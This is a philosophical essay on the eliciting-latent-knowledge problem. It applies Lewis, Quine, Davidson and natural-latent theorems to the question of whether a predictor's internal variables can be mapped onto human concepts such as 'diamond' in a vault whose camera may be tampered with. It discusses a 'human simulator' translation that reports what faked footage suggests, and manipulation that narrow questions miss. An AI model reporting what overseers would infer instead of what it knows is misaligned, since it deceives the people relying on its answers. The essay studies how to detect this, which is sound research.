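Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis leaves it to physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and counts other properties as more natural the shorter their definitions in those terms. Diamond is fairly natural by this standard because it can be defined briefly as carbon whose atoms each bond to four others.

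A word then refers to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to the way people use the word. Lewis illustrates this with a cat called Bruce and the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is a much better candidate for a name because density and chemical composition change abruptly where he ends, with no such change at the edge of the chunk. The naturalness constraint rules out most of the rearranged interpretations in Putnam's argument. It applies to the things themselves, so speakers don't have to intend to refer to natural things.

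Lewis makes a similar argument about thoughts, which applies more directly to a predictor. Suppose we know only how someone's internal states respond to evidence and produce behaviour. Call two possible worlds equivalent if the person's evidence and behaviour are the same in both. If we swap equivalent worlds in our account of what the person believes and wants, the account will fit just as well. For someone who sees only the camera footage, a vault with a diamond and a vault with a perfect fake are equivalent. Lewis concludes that interpretation also needs a presumption in favour of reasonable and natural contents. For example, we should take people to expect emeralds to be green, not grue.

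### Naturalness applied to the vault

In the model with two latent variables, this criterion improves on simplicity, because counting logic gates gave different answers for different predictors. The mixed translation reports tampering when there is a diamond or someone has tampered with the camera, but not both. That property is less natural than tampering, whichever variables the predictor stores.

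The swapped translation is still a problem because it assigns the same two properties to the same two words in the opposite order, which leaves the total naturalness unchanged. We would need other beliefs, such as that diamonds are hard, to choose between the two translations.

The human simulator's "diamond" means roughly "whatever would make a person who saw the footage infer a diamond". A physical definition would have to describe cameras and human inference, so it looks much longer than the definition of diamond. But the correct translation's advantage depends on diamond having a short definition. In the Game of Life world, "alive" and "dead" are the perfectly natural properties, and an object might be an irregular pattern of a million cells. As before, its definition is then longer than the human rules about cell counts, so the simulator's concept is more natural. Lewis's account specifies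 the language for measuring length, but the correct translation can still be long in that language.

The measure may not be well defined even in our own world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* lists many candidates for the perfectly natural properties behind mass, including exact masses, ratios between two objects' masses, and relations between objects and numbers. The choice among them could affect how long other definitions are. The entry also reports Theodore Sider's objection that "green" and "grue" may both have only infinitely long definitions in physical terms, which would make them equally natural. It adds that Dorr and Hawthorne suggest asking whether any single ranking of properties can play all the roles philosophers assign to naturalness. For example, the properties with the shortest physical definitions may not be the easiest to refer to.

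*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) shows how words could refer to the wrong things because the right things have long definitions. If all the sentences that people consider too obvious to question could be true together in a world with finitely many things, a standard construction in logic provides an interpretation that makes every one of them true of numbers. The interpretation needs only finitely many numbers, so a finite list can define each word. Williams then considers a series of worlds that are like ours from the quarks up, but each has one more layer of smaller particles beneath the quarks than the last. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "human" in fundamental terms but not the lists of numbers. Eventually the lists are the shorter definitions, and people's names for one another refer to numbers. ARC's example of a predictor that describes people in terms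 of molecules, atoms or fields has the same structure.

Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, replies that "use plus naturalness" is at best a heuristic, and that Lewis's theory escapes this objection when correctly interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the simple version a toy theory. Lewis's full account starts from the beliefs and desires that best fit a person's behaviour, then uses a community's linguistic conventions to work out what its sentences mean. This is a good defence of Lewis on human language, but it helps less with a predictor's latent variables, which belong to no community and have no conventions.

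The other worry is that the human concepts we most want to translate may not be very natural. "Vault" depends on what people use a room for, and "safe" depends on who is supposed to have the diamond and what might happen to it. Even words for minerals can be less natural than they seem. Before the nineteenth century nobody knew that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

Lewis accepts that categories like cats and puddles are far from the fundamental properties of physics. They are still far more natural than most classes of things, and a word can refer to something fairly unnatural if its use requires it. But Lewis accepts that the balance between naturalness and use is vague, so some words have no fully determinate reference. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* discusses one repair, which is to measure eligibility relative to the interpreter's own kind. That would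 make "vault" a better candidate for people, but it would give up the idea that the world makes the same concepts eligible for every predictor.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's mathematical version doesn't require a list of fundamental properties. It starts with two observable parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a probability distribution over them. A latent variable Λ is natural over the two parts if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once Λ is known:

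P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In practice this will only be approximately true, so the condition allows a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. A thermometer in either half gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one half reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

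We can calculate the errors for a coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and someone flips it in two batches. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. How closely it satisfies redundancy depends on the size of the batches.

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the type after one batch | Bound on the translation error |
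|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits | 0.0054 bits |

The last column comes from Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem. Let Λ_H be the human's latent variable and Λ_P the predictor's. If Λ_P satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and either part determines Λ_H with error ε_red, then

H(Λ_H | Λ_P) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This holds because the two parts are independent given Λ_P, so Λ_P must contain any information they share. Both parts contain Λ_H, so Λ_P must contain it too. With batches of ten flips, any latent variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore reveal the coin's type almost perfectly. The predictor might represent the coin's shape and weight distribution and have no variable for "type", but a function from its variables to the type would still exist. With single flips, the bound is almost the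 full bit of initial uncertainty, so it guarantees almost nothing.

In the paper's example, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The quantity to translate is the median of the first batch, which is whether most of its flips came up heads. The first batch determines this median exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If all we know is that most flips were heads, learning that one batch had 900 heads still changes our estimate for the other to about 900.

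If two latent variables are both natural over the same parts, each determines the other. Conversely, Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if the human's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, there is no guarantee that every latent variable the predictor might use determines it. The predictor could use X₁ as its latent variable, since the parts are trivially independent given X₁, and X₁ alone would not determine the human's latent. A translation might still exist in a particular case.

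This result is stronger than most identifiability theorems in one respect, because it allows the two models to have entirely different latent variables. But it assumes that the human and the predictor give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to separate them. They can disagree about other observations, so one could look for parts of the world that people already predict well. Even there, a useful natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either part alone.

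### Two cameras with the same fake

Redundancy causes trouble when someone tampers with the observations. If the human can work out Λ_H from X₁ alone, the translation that the theorem guarantees always agrees with what the human would infer from X₁. This agreement is harmless when the inference is correct, but the human simulator also gives the inferred answer, even when tampering has misled the human.

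Suppose the vault has two cameras, and tampering puts the same fake diamond in both pictures. Then

C₁ = C₂ = a OR b.

The variable a OR b is an exact natural latent over the two pictures. Each picture determines it, and once we know it, neither picture adds any information about the other. But it means "the cameras show a diamond", not "there is a diamond". The presence of the diamond, a, fails redundancy because the pictures don't determine it. In the earlier example where plans usually lost the diamond and faked the picture, a was 1 with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. Looking at the pictures then reduces the uncertainty about a only from 0.469 bits to 0.455 bits.

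A criterion that matched "diamond" to the natural latent over the pictures would therefore select D = C, the human simulator. It would also accept D = NOT C, because the conditions determine a latent only up to a relabelling of its values.

A defender could instead choose separate pieces of the stone as the parts. Every piece of a diamond has the same crystal structure, so "diamond" is plausibly a natural latent over those pieces, while a glass fake would have a different structure throughout. But the theorem applies only to variables that the human and the predictor share. If they share only the camera footage, someone must first find the pieces of the stone in the predictor's state, which is already a translation.

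### Kinds, lasting facts and single events

General concepts seem to meet the conditions best. Like the type of the coin, what diamonds have in common can be learned from either half of a large collection, so a predictor with enough data would plausibly have a concept close to "diamond" as a kind of thing.

Whether a particular diamond is in a particular vault may also qualify as a natural latent if the answer stays the same for long enough. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one component of the state almost certainly persists while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The persistent component is then approximately a natural latent between an earlier and a later state. A diamond in a locked vault persists in this way until someone steals it.

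Tampering may happen only once, but redundancy holds if it leaves several traces that are each enough to reveal it, such as scratches on the camera, a log entry and a ladder against the wall. A careful intruder removes these traces, so redundancy no longer holds. The theorem therefore offers the least protection for facts that someone has worked to hide.

The error terms are also averages, so rare events contribute little to them. If tampering occurs in one case in 10,000, the total uncertainty about it is only about 0.0015 bits. Tampering therefore meets the redundancy condition to within that error even if no observation is related to it. A translation that never reported tampering would be within the same error.

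Even for concepts that meet both conditions, the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists. People and AI systems still have to do what Wentworth and Lorell call the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

### Do trained models converge?

Whether different predictors find the same concepts is partly an empirical question. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They had found that more capable models tended to have more similar representations.

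Researchers can measure similarity by giving a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching captions. For each item, they list its ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

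Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two biases in the comparison. On some measures, wider networks look more similar even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs to compare. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images and captions no longer matched, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would produce.

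They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

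The difference may depend on whether a measure uses distances, rather than on whether it is local or global. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a global measure that ignores distances. It found the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, then counted the links that the two models shared. This overlap generally grew with capability, even after the same correction. When linked items also had to be about the same distance apart in both models, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, for neighbours as well as for the global network. This matters for translation because several methods that align models by structure alone rely on distances.

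Global convergence is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the trend in CKA because of how it treats the maximum over layers. They also point out that the original hypothesis is much stronger than its main evidence, shared neighbours, can support.

These tests mostly compare models of images, video and text. Few of them cover predictors that forecast the results of actions, which is the case that matters for the vault. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that case as largely unexplored. Comparisons between models and people are also at an early stage, though *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out to test whether the factors that make models more similar to each other also make them more similar to human brain activity.

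Convergence makes it more likely that a predictor has something close to a typical human concept, but it doesn't show which of the predictor's variables that is. If one model stores a state as (a, b) and another as (b, a), every distance between states is the same in both. All of these measures would then give a perfect score without revealing which coordinate stands for the diamond.

A high average can also hide failures in rare cases, as it can in intervention tests. If 5 of 1,024 test items were thefts with a faked picture, their neighbour lists would have only about 0.5 per cent of the weight in the overlap score.

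Models can also converge on the wrong concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes a representation's content, and connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. The latent variable m, which couldn't distinguish a diamond from its image, was an example of that problem. If many models learn from footage in which real diamonds and convincing fakes look the same, the models may all group the two together. Their agreement would be evidence that they had learned the same concept, but that concept would be closer to the human simulator's "diamond" than to the concept of a real diamond.

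## Is there a fact about which translation is right?

When two conflicting translations pass every test, one of them may be right even though the tests can't show which, which is called underdetermination. For example, there was a definite number of dinosaurs alive on a particular day, but nobody will ever know it. Or nothing may make either translation right, which is called indeterminacy. For example, nobody could discover whether the zero line of longitude "really" runs through Greenwich or Paris, because its position is a convention.

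To get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, an argument needs two premises:

1. The conflicting translations fit all the facts of a certain kind equally well.
2. No other kind of fact could make a translation right.

The model with two latent variables, C = a OR b, supports the first premise, because the intended and swapped translations both match its predictions, causal arrows and response to interventions. The second premise is much harder to defend, and Willard Van Orman Quine made the best-known attempt.

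### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and finds that people say yes whenever they can see a rabbit. But anyone who sees a rabbit also sees an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so "gavagai" could refer to any of the three.

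The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out rabbit parts. Quine replies that the test assumes a translation of "is the same as" (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", people would say "yes" even if "gavagai" referred to a rabbit part.

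These alternatives don't affect whether whole sentences are true, but Quine also has a broader argument about whole sentences. Two theories can disagree about what can't be observed and still agree about every possible observation. So the linguist could match all the sentences that report observations and still attribute either theory to the speakers. Quine concludes that rival translation manuals could fit everything people are disposed to say and yet conflict. Darmstadter, in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, points out that this has awkward consequences for ordinary talk about belief, since the rival translations of a sentence may differ in truth value.

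In a later formulation, which *quine quo* reproduces, Quine says that two manuals may each work alone but produce incoherent results if someone alternates between them. In the vault example, if someone reads D by the intended translation and T by the swapped one, both come from a. When there is tampering but no diamond, D and T are then both read as 0, which implies a picture without a diamond, but the picture shows one. Quine adds that rival manuals can be used together to translate English perversely into English. Here, the intended translation takes "diamond" to a, and the swapped translation takes a back to "tampering".

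Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different. Once scientists settle on a theory of nature, it fixes the facts about temperature, because it fixes how fast molecules move, but it leaves the choice between translation manuals open. As a physicalist, Quine held that a question has no right answer if the physical facts don't settle it. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, stresses that Quine denied there are meanings to find, rather than just claiming that they are hard to find.

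This reply depends on which physical facts count as relevant. For Quine, they were people's dispositions to assent and dissent. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that the argument about whole theories works only if there are no facts about translation beyond which observation sentences match. Anyone who grants that premise has already accepted indeterminacy, so the point about rival theories adds nothing. Quine therefore needs the premise but has not given an independent argument for it.

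### Reading the whole mechanism

Quine's linguist had only people's behaviour and surroundings as evidence. The owner of a predictor can also record every latent variable, change it and rerun the forecast. In 1974, David Lewis imagined similar access to a person called Karl, and asked how all the physical facts about Karl could determine what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task. The task is more realistic for AI systems, because researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and its states.

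Better access to a network's variables doesn't refute Quine, who claimed that translation would remain open even given "the whole truth about nature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (such as a pattern of activity) from its content (what the pattern represents). Reading and changing a network's variables gives direct information about vehicles. In the small model, it reveals two variables and an OR rule, but not which variable represents the diamond. Geiger and colleagues note that many authors have argued similarly about brains, saying that scientists with unlimited power to record and alter neural activity might still be far from understanding thought.

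Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies Quine's argument to black-box algorithms and concludes that people can only ever give them partial and broad interpretations. One reason Demichelis gives is that nobody has complete and unambiguous information about a model. This is a good reason to expect underdetermination, but it doesn't establish indeterminacy, which would have to remain even with complete information.

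The strongest reply to Quine is that the restriction to behaviour makes much less sense for a predictor. People learn words by observing how others use them, so it is reasonable to think that a word's meaning includes nothing that others couldn't observe. Training, by contrast, sets a predictor's latent variables by changing the network's weights directly, so there is no obvious reason to ignore the mechanism, its history or its surroundings when asking what those variables represent.

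Some of those facts distinguish the diamond from tampering, but no comparable facts distinguish a rabbit from its parts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are rabbit parts, so a word that correlates with one correlates equally well with the other. Diamonds and tampering often occur separately. Across the plans that someone carries out, a matches the presence of a diamond in all four possible states but matches tampering in only two. This is a physical fact, though it concerns the vault as well as the predictor. If it helps determine what a represents, the swapped translation is wrong, even though the two models don't show that it is.

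A follower of Quine could reply that no physical fact makes correlation the right basis for content. This objection has some force where theories of content disagree, as they do about the variable m, which matched the diamond and its image equally well throughout training. It has less force for a and b, because any theory that gives weight to correlation translates them the same way. Chalmers reports that most theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or increasingly both. Theories based only on use often leave many contents undetermined, just as the OR rule doesn't distinguish a from b.

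Chalmers also suggests that an interpreter who doesn't know a system's surroundings could replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That would not help in the vault, where the corresponding description fits a and b equally well. So if there is a fact that favours the intended translation, it lies partly outside the predictor.

### A right translation that no test finds

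Realists about content hold that one translation can be right even if no available test identifies it. For example, if causal history determines what b represents, deleting the training records would stop the owner from finding out but wouldn't change what b represents.

Realists can also appeal to what people know about their own words. If Quine is right, the indeterminacy applies to one's own language too, so there is no fact about whether a person who asks for a diamond means diamonds or something else. John Searle and others consider this unacceptable, because people know what they mean without interpreting their own behaviour. This is a serious objection to Quine's general thesis, but in the vault it helps only with the human's half of the translation, because the owner may know what "diamond" means without having any such knowledge of a.

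*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) uses conscious experience to argue for determinate content. If a brain state is the experience of seeing a red square, it can't equally well be the experience of seeing a green triangle, whatever code an outside interpreter uses. The paper proposes that the relations among a system's states may fix their content. It treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, with high ambiguity if many interpretations are equally probable and low ambiguity if the probability is concentrated on a few.

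In the small model, six translations survived when one-to-one recodings were allowed. If they are equally probable, the ambiguity is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If only the intended and swapped translations are left and they are equally probable, it is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The relations within the predictor can't remove this last bit, because exchanging a and b preserves them all. The argument from experience doesn't remove it either, unless the predictor is conscious and its experience of a differs from its experience of b.

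A realist who relies on history faces another difficulty. "Swampman" is an imaginary being formed by chance as an exact physical copy of a person, but with no past. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would not immediately have settled content. By the same reasoning, if chance produced an exact copy of a trained predictor, the original's b could represent tampering while the copy's b represented nothing yet. The two would give the same forecasts, and anyone trying to protect a diamond would have equal reason to consult either one. Such a realist may be right about content, but what a variable reliably indicates matters more for this purpose.

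### Predictors without human concepts

Eliminativists hold that some familiar mental categories correspond to nothing real and that science should drop them. Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued this about belief and desire. Chalmers considers extending the argument to AI, which may be so unlike a human mind that it needs its own explanatory framework. In the vault example, an eliminativist would say that some predictors have no state that means "there is a diamond", so no translation of that sentence could be right.

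This is plainly correct for some predictors. If a predictor has nothing better than m, any answer about the diamond itself would come from the translator rather than the predictor, so the correct result is "this predictor has no answer".

It is harder to defend as a general claim about alien predictors. A predictor may have no single variable for diamonds but still carry the information across many variables, as a grid does when it stores what is at each position. Chalmers similarly argues that a system can have beliefs without storing sentences or having beliefs as basic parts of its design. He suggests looking for "generalized" attitudes that needn't involve a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. On this view, even if we stopped describing a predictor as having human beliefs, we would still have to ask what its states represent.

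### The best interpretation, ties included

Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation attributes to it, so they don't look for a hidden fact that makes one translation right. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a version from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. On this view, researchers can study a system's beliefs without finding a sentence written inside it. The view also explains why people can correctly attribute beliefs to one another without knowing any neuroscience.

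The difficulty is that there may be more than one best interpretation. Daniel Dennett argues, in "Real Patterns" (1991) and elsewhere, that the patterns in a system's behaviour are real, but that different sets of beliefs can capture them equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. A predictor's only actions are its forecasts, and the intended and swapped translations explain these equally well. So on Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which translation is right.

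Lewis was more optimistic. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he proposed six constraints on interpreting Karl:

- Karl believes and desires roughly what he should, given his circumstances.
- Karl's beliefs and desires give him reasons for what he does.
- Karl normally asserts only what he thinks is very probably true.
- The meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
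- Karl's beliefs normally show in his dispositions to speak.
- Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings stay the same whichever language the interpreter uses to state them.

Lewis allowed for mild indeterminacy, such as whether a word refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. But if two interpretations satisfied all six constraints perfectly and still attributed radically different beliefs, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. That conclusion is reasonable for the swapped translation, since a constraint about the vault itself would exclude it. However, it doesn't show that such a constraint always exists.

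Several of Lewis's constraints also hardly apply to a bare predictor, which makes no assertions and may have no desires. Charity, the principle that Karl believes what he should, still applies, but Quine's and Lewis's versions of it favour different translations. In the earlier example, most plans lost the diamond and faked the picture, while the human expected the reverse. Quine's version favours agreement with the interpreter, so it selects the swapped translation, under which the predictor shares the human's expectations. Lewis's version attributes to the predictor the beliefs it should have given its own evidence. The predictor has learned what these plans do, so it should expect most of them to lose the diamond, which favours the intended translation. But to apply Lewis's version, the interpreter must already know what the plans do.

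Donald Davidson, who introduced the idea of radical interpretation, thought there can be facts about meaning even when rival interpretations tie. He compared the interpretations to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, one interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and another could take it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome. If the second interpreter also takes "is a city in Italy" to mean "is an area 100 miles south of a city in Italy", both give "Rome is a city in Italy" the same truth value.

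Davidson also discussed a case in which the choice of interpretation does change whether a statement counts as true. Someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that this person means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that the person means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson held that either interpretation is acceptable if the interpreter uses it consistently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he differed from Quine in concluding that the existence of equally acceptable interpretations shows only that there are different ways to capture the facts about meaning.

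The comparison with temperature works if everyone knows which scale is in use. An owner who knows that a translation is swapped can read "tampering" as "diamond" and lose nothing. Similarly, Bostrom describes a program that translates German into excellent English but puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very valuable, because a secretary could delete the extra words, but it would still translate every sentence wrongly. The owner of the vault wants an answer in ordinary English, so being repairable doesn't make the swapped translation correct.

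*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* sets aside whether interpretationism is true and considers whether attributed beliefs help predict what language models do. This is a sensible way to study language models, which do far more than predict footage. If a model can also choose whether to send a guard, its choices might show which variable it treats as a sign of trouble for the diamond. But we need to know the model's goals to interpret this evidence. If we swapped the goals we attribute to the model along with the beliefs, so that it had the goal of preserving whatever b represents, the swapped interpretation might fit its choices too.

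### Where the admissible translations agree

The temperature example suggests a view between full determinacy and none. "Is the kettle hotter than the room?" has the same answer on both scales, while "Is the reading above 50?" may not. Similarly, some questions about a predictor may have a definite answer even if no single translation is right.

To make this precise, call a translation admissible if it meets every constraint on a correct translation, and let A be the set of admissible translations. Let q be a question about the human's variables and s a state of the predictor. The answer v is determinate in state s if

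q(φ(s)) = v for every translation φ in A.

If two admissible translations give different answers, the question has no determinate answer in that state. Philosophers treat vague words the same way. There may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald from not bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line.

Suppose that the intended and swapped translations of C = a OR b are the only admissible ones. The answers are then as follows:

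| a, b | Intended translation | Swapped translation | Is there a diamond or tampering? | Is there a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | D = 0, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 0 | No | No |
| 1, 0 | D = 1, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 1 | Yes | No determinate answer |
| 0, 1 | D = 0, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 | Yes | No determinate answer |
| 1, 1 | D = 1, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 1 | Yes | Yes |

"Is there a diamond or tampering?" has a determinate answer in all four states, but "Is there a diamond?" has one only when a and b agree. When they differ, it is determinate that there is a diamond or tampering, but it is determinate neither that there is a diamond nor that there is tampering.

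The first question has a determinate answer, but anyone could get it from the forecast, because in the human's model the picture shows a diamond exactly when there is a diamond or tampering. The predictor also determines some things that the picture does not. Under both translations, the answer to "Are there both a diamond and tampering?" is "yes" when a and b are both 1 and "no" otherwise, but the picture looks the same whether there is a diamond, tampering, or both.

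There are 16 yes-or-no questions about D and T, if each is a rule that gives an answer for all four combinations of their values. The 8 whose answers don't change when D and T are exchanged are the only ones with a determinate answer in every state of the predictor. If all six one-to-one translations that preserve the picture in A are allowed, only 4 questions still have determinate answers. Two of these ask whether the picture shows a diamond or whether it doesn't, and each of the other two has the same answer in every state. So on the middle view, there is knowledge that goes beyond the observations only if the constraints have already excluded most of the rival translations.

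This is a strong reason to treat indeterminacy as a matter of degree. Bostrom distinguishes radical differences in meaning from differences in fine detail, and thinks the overall degree of indeterminacy is probably not very high. Translations that disagree about whether a diamond on the threshold counts as "in the room" would still agree in nearly all cases. The swapped translation differs radically from the intended one, since the two disagree whenever exactly one of a and b is 1.

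### When someone needs an answer

Someone who only wants to describe the predictor accurately can stop at "no determinate answer", but the owner of the vault has to accept or reject a plan. The question about the diamond has no determinate answer both when the plan is ordinary and safe (a = 1, b = 0) and when there is a theft with a faked picture (a = 0, b = 1). These are the two cases the owner most needs to tell apart.

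If we accepted a plan only when every admissible translation reports a diamond, we would never accept a plan that loses the diamond, but every plan we accepted would also compromise the camera. Suppose, as earlier, that the diamond stays in place with probability 0.9, tampering has probability 0.01, and the two are independent. Whether the diamond is there then has a determinate answer in only 10.8 per cent of cases. We would accept only the 0.9 per cent with both a diamond and tampering, and reject the 89.1 per cent in which the diamond is safe and the camera is sound.

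The owner therefore has a strong reason to look for further constraints. But needing an answer doesn't show that there is one, and an arbitrary tie-breaker could do harm. For example, the owner could give every question a determinate answer in every state by stipulating that D is whichever variable is 1 more often. If most plans lose the diamond and fake the picture, as in the earlier example, this rule selects b, and in most of the thefts the owner is told that the diamond is there. Unlike the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which is harmless to anyone who knows the scale, the choice of tie-breaker can lead an owner who takes the word "diamond" at face value to lose the diamond.

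*Constituting What Counts* recommends giving up the search for a single right ontology and building an interface between the human's picture of the world and the model's. People would decide which lasting things the system reasons about, such as a diamond, and the machine would infer what happens to them. The paper gives people this decision because they are accountable for the results, not because machines are incapable of choosing. This is a good way to settle what the owner means by "diamond", including whether a laboratory-grown stone counts, but it doesn't determine which of two existing latent variables carries information about the diamond.

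A better constraint would use the fact that a matches diamonds and b matches tampering across the plans that people carry out. This is the fact that matters to the owner, and even someone who rejects all talk of content can accept it. The constraint excludes the swapped translation and gives "Is there a diamond?" a determinate answer in all four states. If tampering leaves no trace, the owner may still be unable to check that the match holds, but that would again be underdetermination.

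The constraint doesn't determine which reading is right when the facts fit both equally well, for example when every attack in training began by accessing the same memory location. Suppose a new plan puts a screen in front of the lens without touching the memory, and b is 0. The predictor is wrong about the plan if b means "tampering", but right if b means "accesses that location", in which case it has no variable for this kind of tampering. Unless something else about the predictor's training or mechanism favours one reading, both translations are admissible, and there may be no fact about whether the predictor has made a mistake.

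## Can we manage without a definition?

People often manage without exact definitions. A guard can protect a diamond without knowing how much damage it could take and still be a diamond. The vault's owner might likewise manage without a general criterion for a correct translation. They could ask only questions that have clear answers, trust people to recognise the right translation when they see it, or look for suspicious plans without translating anything.

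### Asking only clear questions

Christiano and colleagues consider only what they call "narrow" elicitation. A question is narrow if it already means something to the person asking and its answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or decide borderline cases. They think there is a good chance this would be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who are safe and have time to grow wiser can settle the hard questions later. If a plan makes it unclear whether anyone is still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject the plan without deciding whether anyone is.

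In practice, this often means asking why something looks the way it does instead of what it is. In the earlier example, someone swapped a chair for a lookalike, and an AI that describes the world as changing fields would be wrong to say that nothing had happened to the chair. It would still clearly be wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, even though people could argue about whether it was still the same chair. Philosophers have long had this argument about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. Whichever side is right, the ship looks the same after many years because people choose new parts that resemble the old ones.

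The same approach works for a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect a solution to ELK to settle it. But an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from an earlier plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured strawberry has no such history. The AI can just say that something beyond the person's understanding happened, without describing the real process.

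How much the AI must report depends on what people think they can explain. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. If Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7", the AI may attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation of such choices. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", the AI would clearly be wrong to say that he learned the answer at school. Christiano and colleagues treat the earlier example of miasma as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning, so it stays outside the narrow questions.

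The main objection is that causal explanations need a translation too. "Nothing has happened to the chair" is a statement in human terms, but in the predictor's terms the fields never stopped changing, and someone must decide which of those changes count as nothing happening. In the model where C = a OR b, the explanation for why the picture shows a diamond is that one of two unnamed variables is 1. On an ordinary day, the swapped translation turns this into "because someone tampered with the camera". Restricting the questions removes disputes about what the human's words mean, but it doesn't determine what the predictor's variables represent. It does make the task smaller, because the owner only needs to distinguish the expected history from all the others.

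Restricting ourselves to narrow questions can also miss manipulation. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote their life to paperclips five years later. Nothing along the way looks wrong to that person, so no narrow question would reveal the manipulation. They hope to detect it by comparing the advertisement with others the person might have watched, almost none of which would have had this result. But an unusual result isn't always bad. For example, staying sane would be unusual if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad.

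### Where the clear cases end

A method for narrow elicitation is useful only if it goes beyond the cases people can label, and it must stop before the questions become unclear. There is an argument that no automatic method can be guaranteed to do both.

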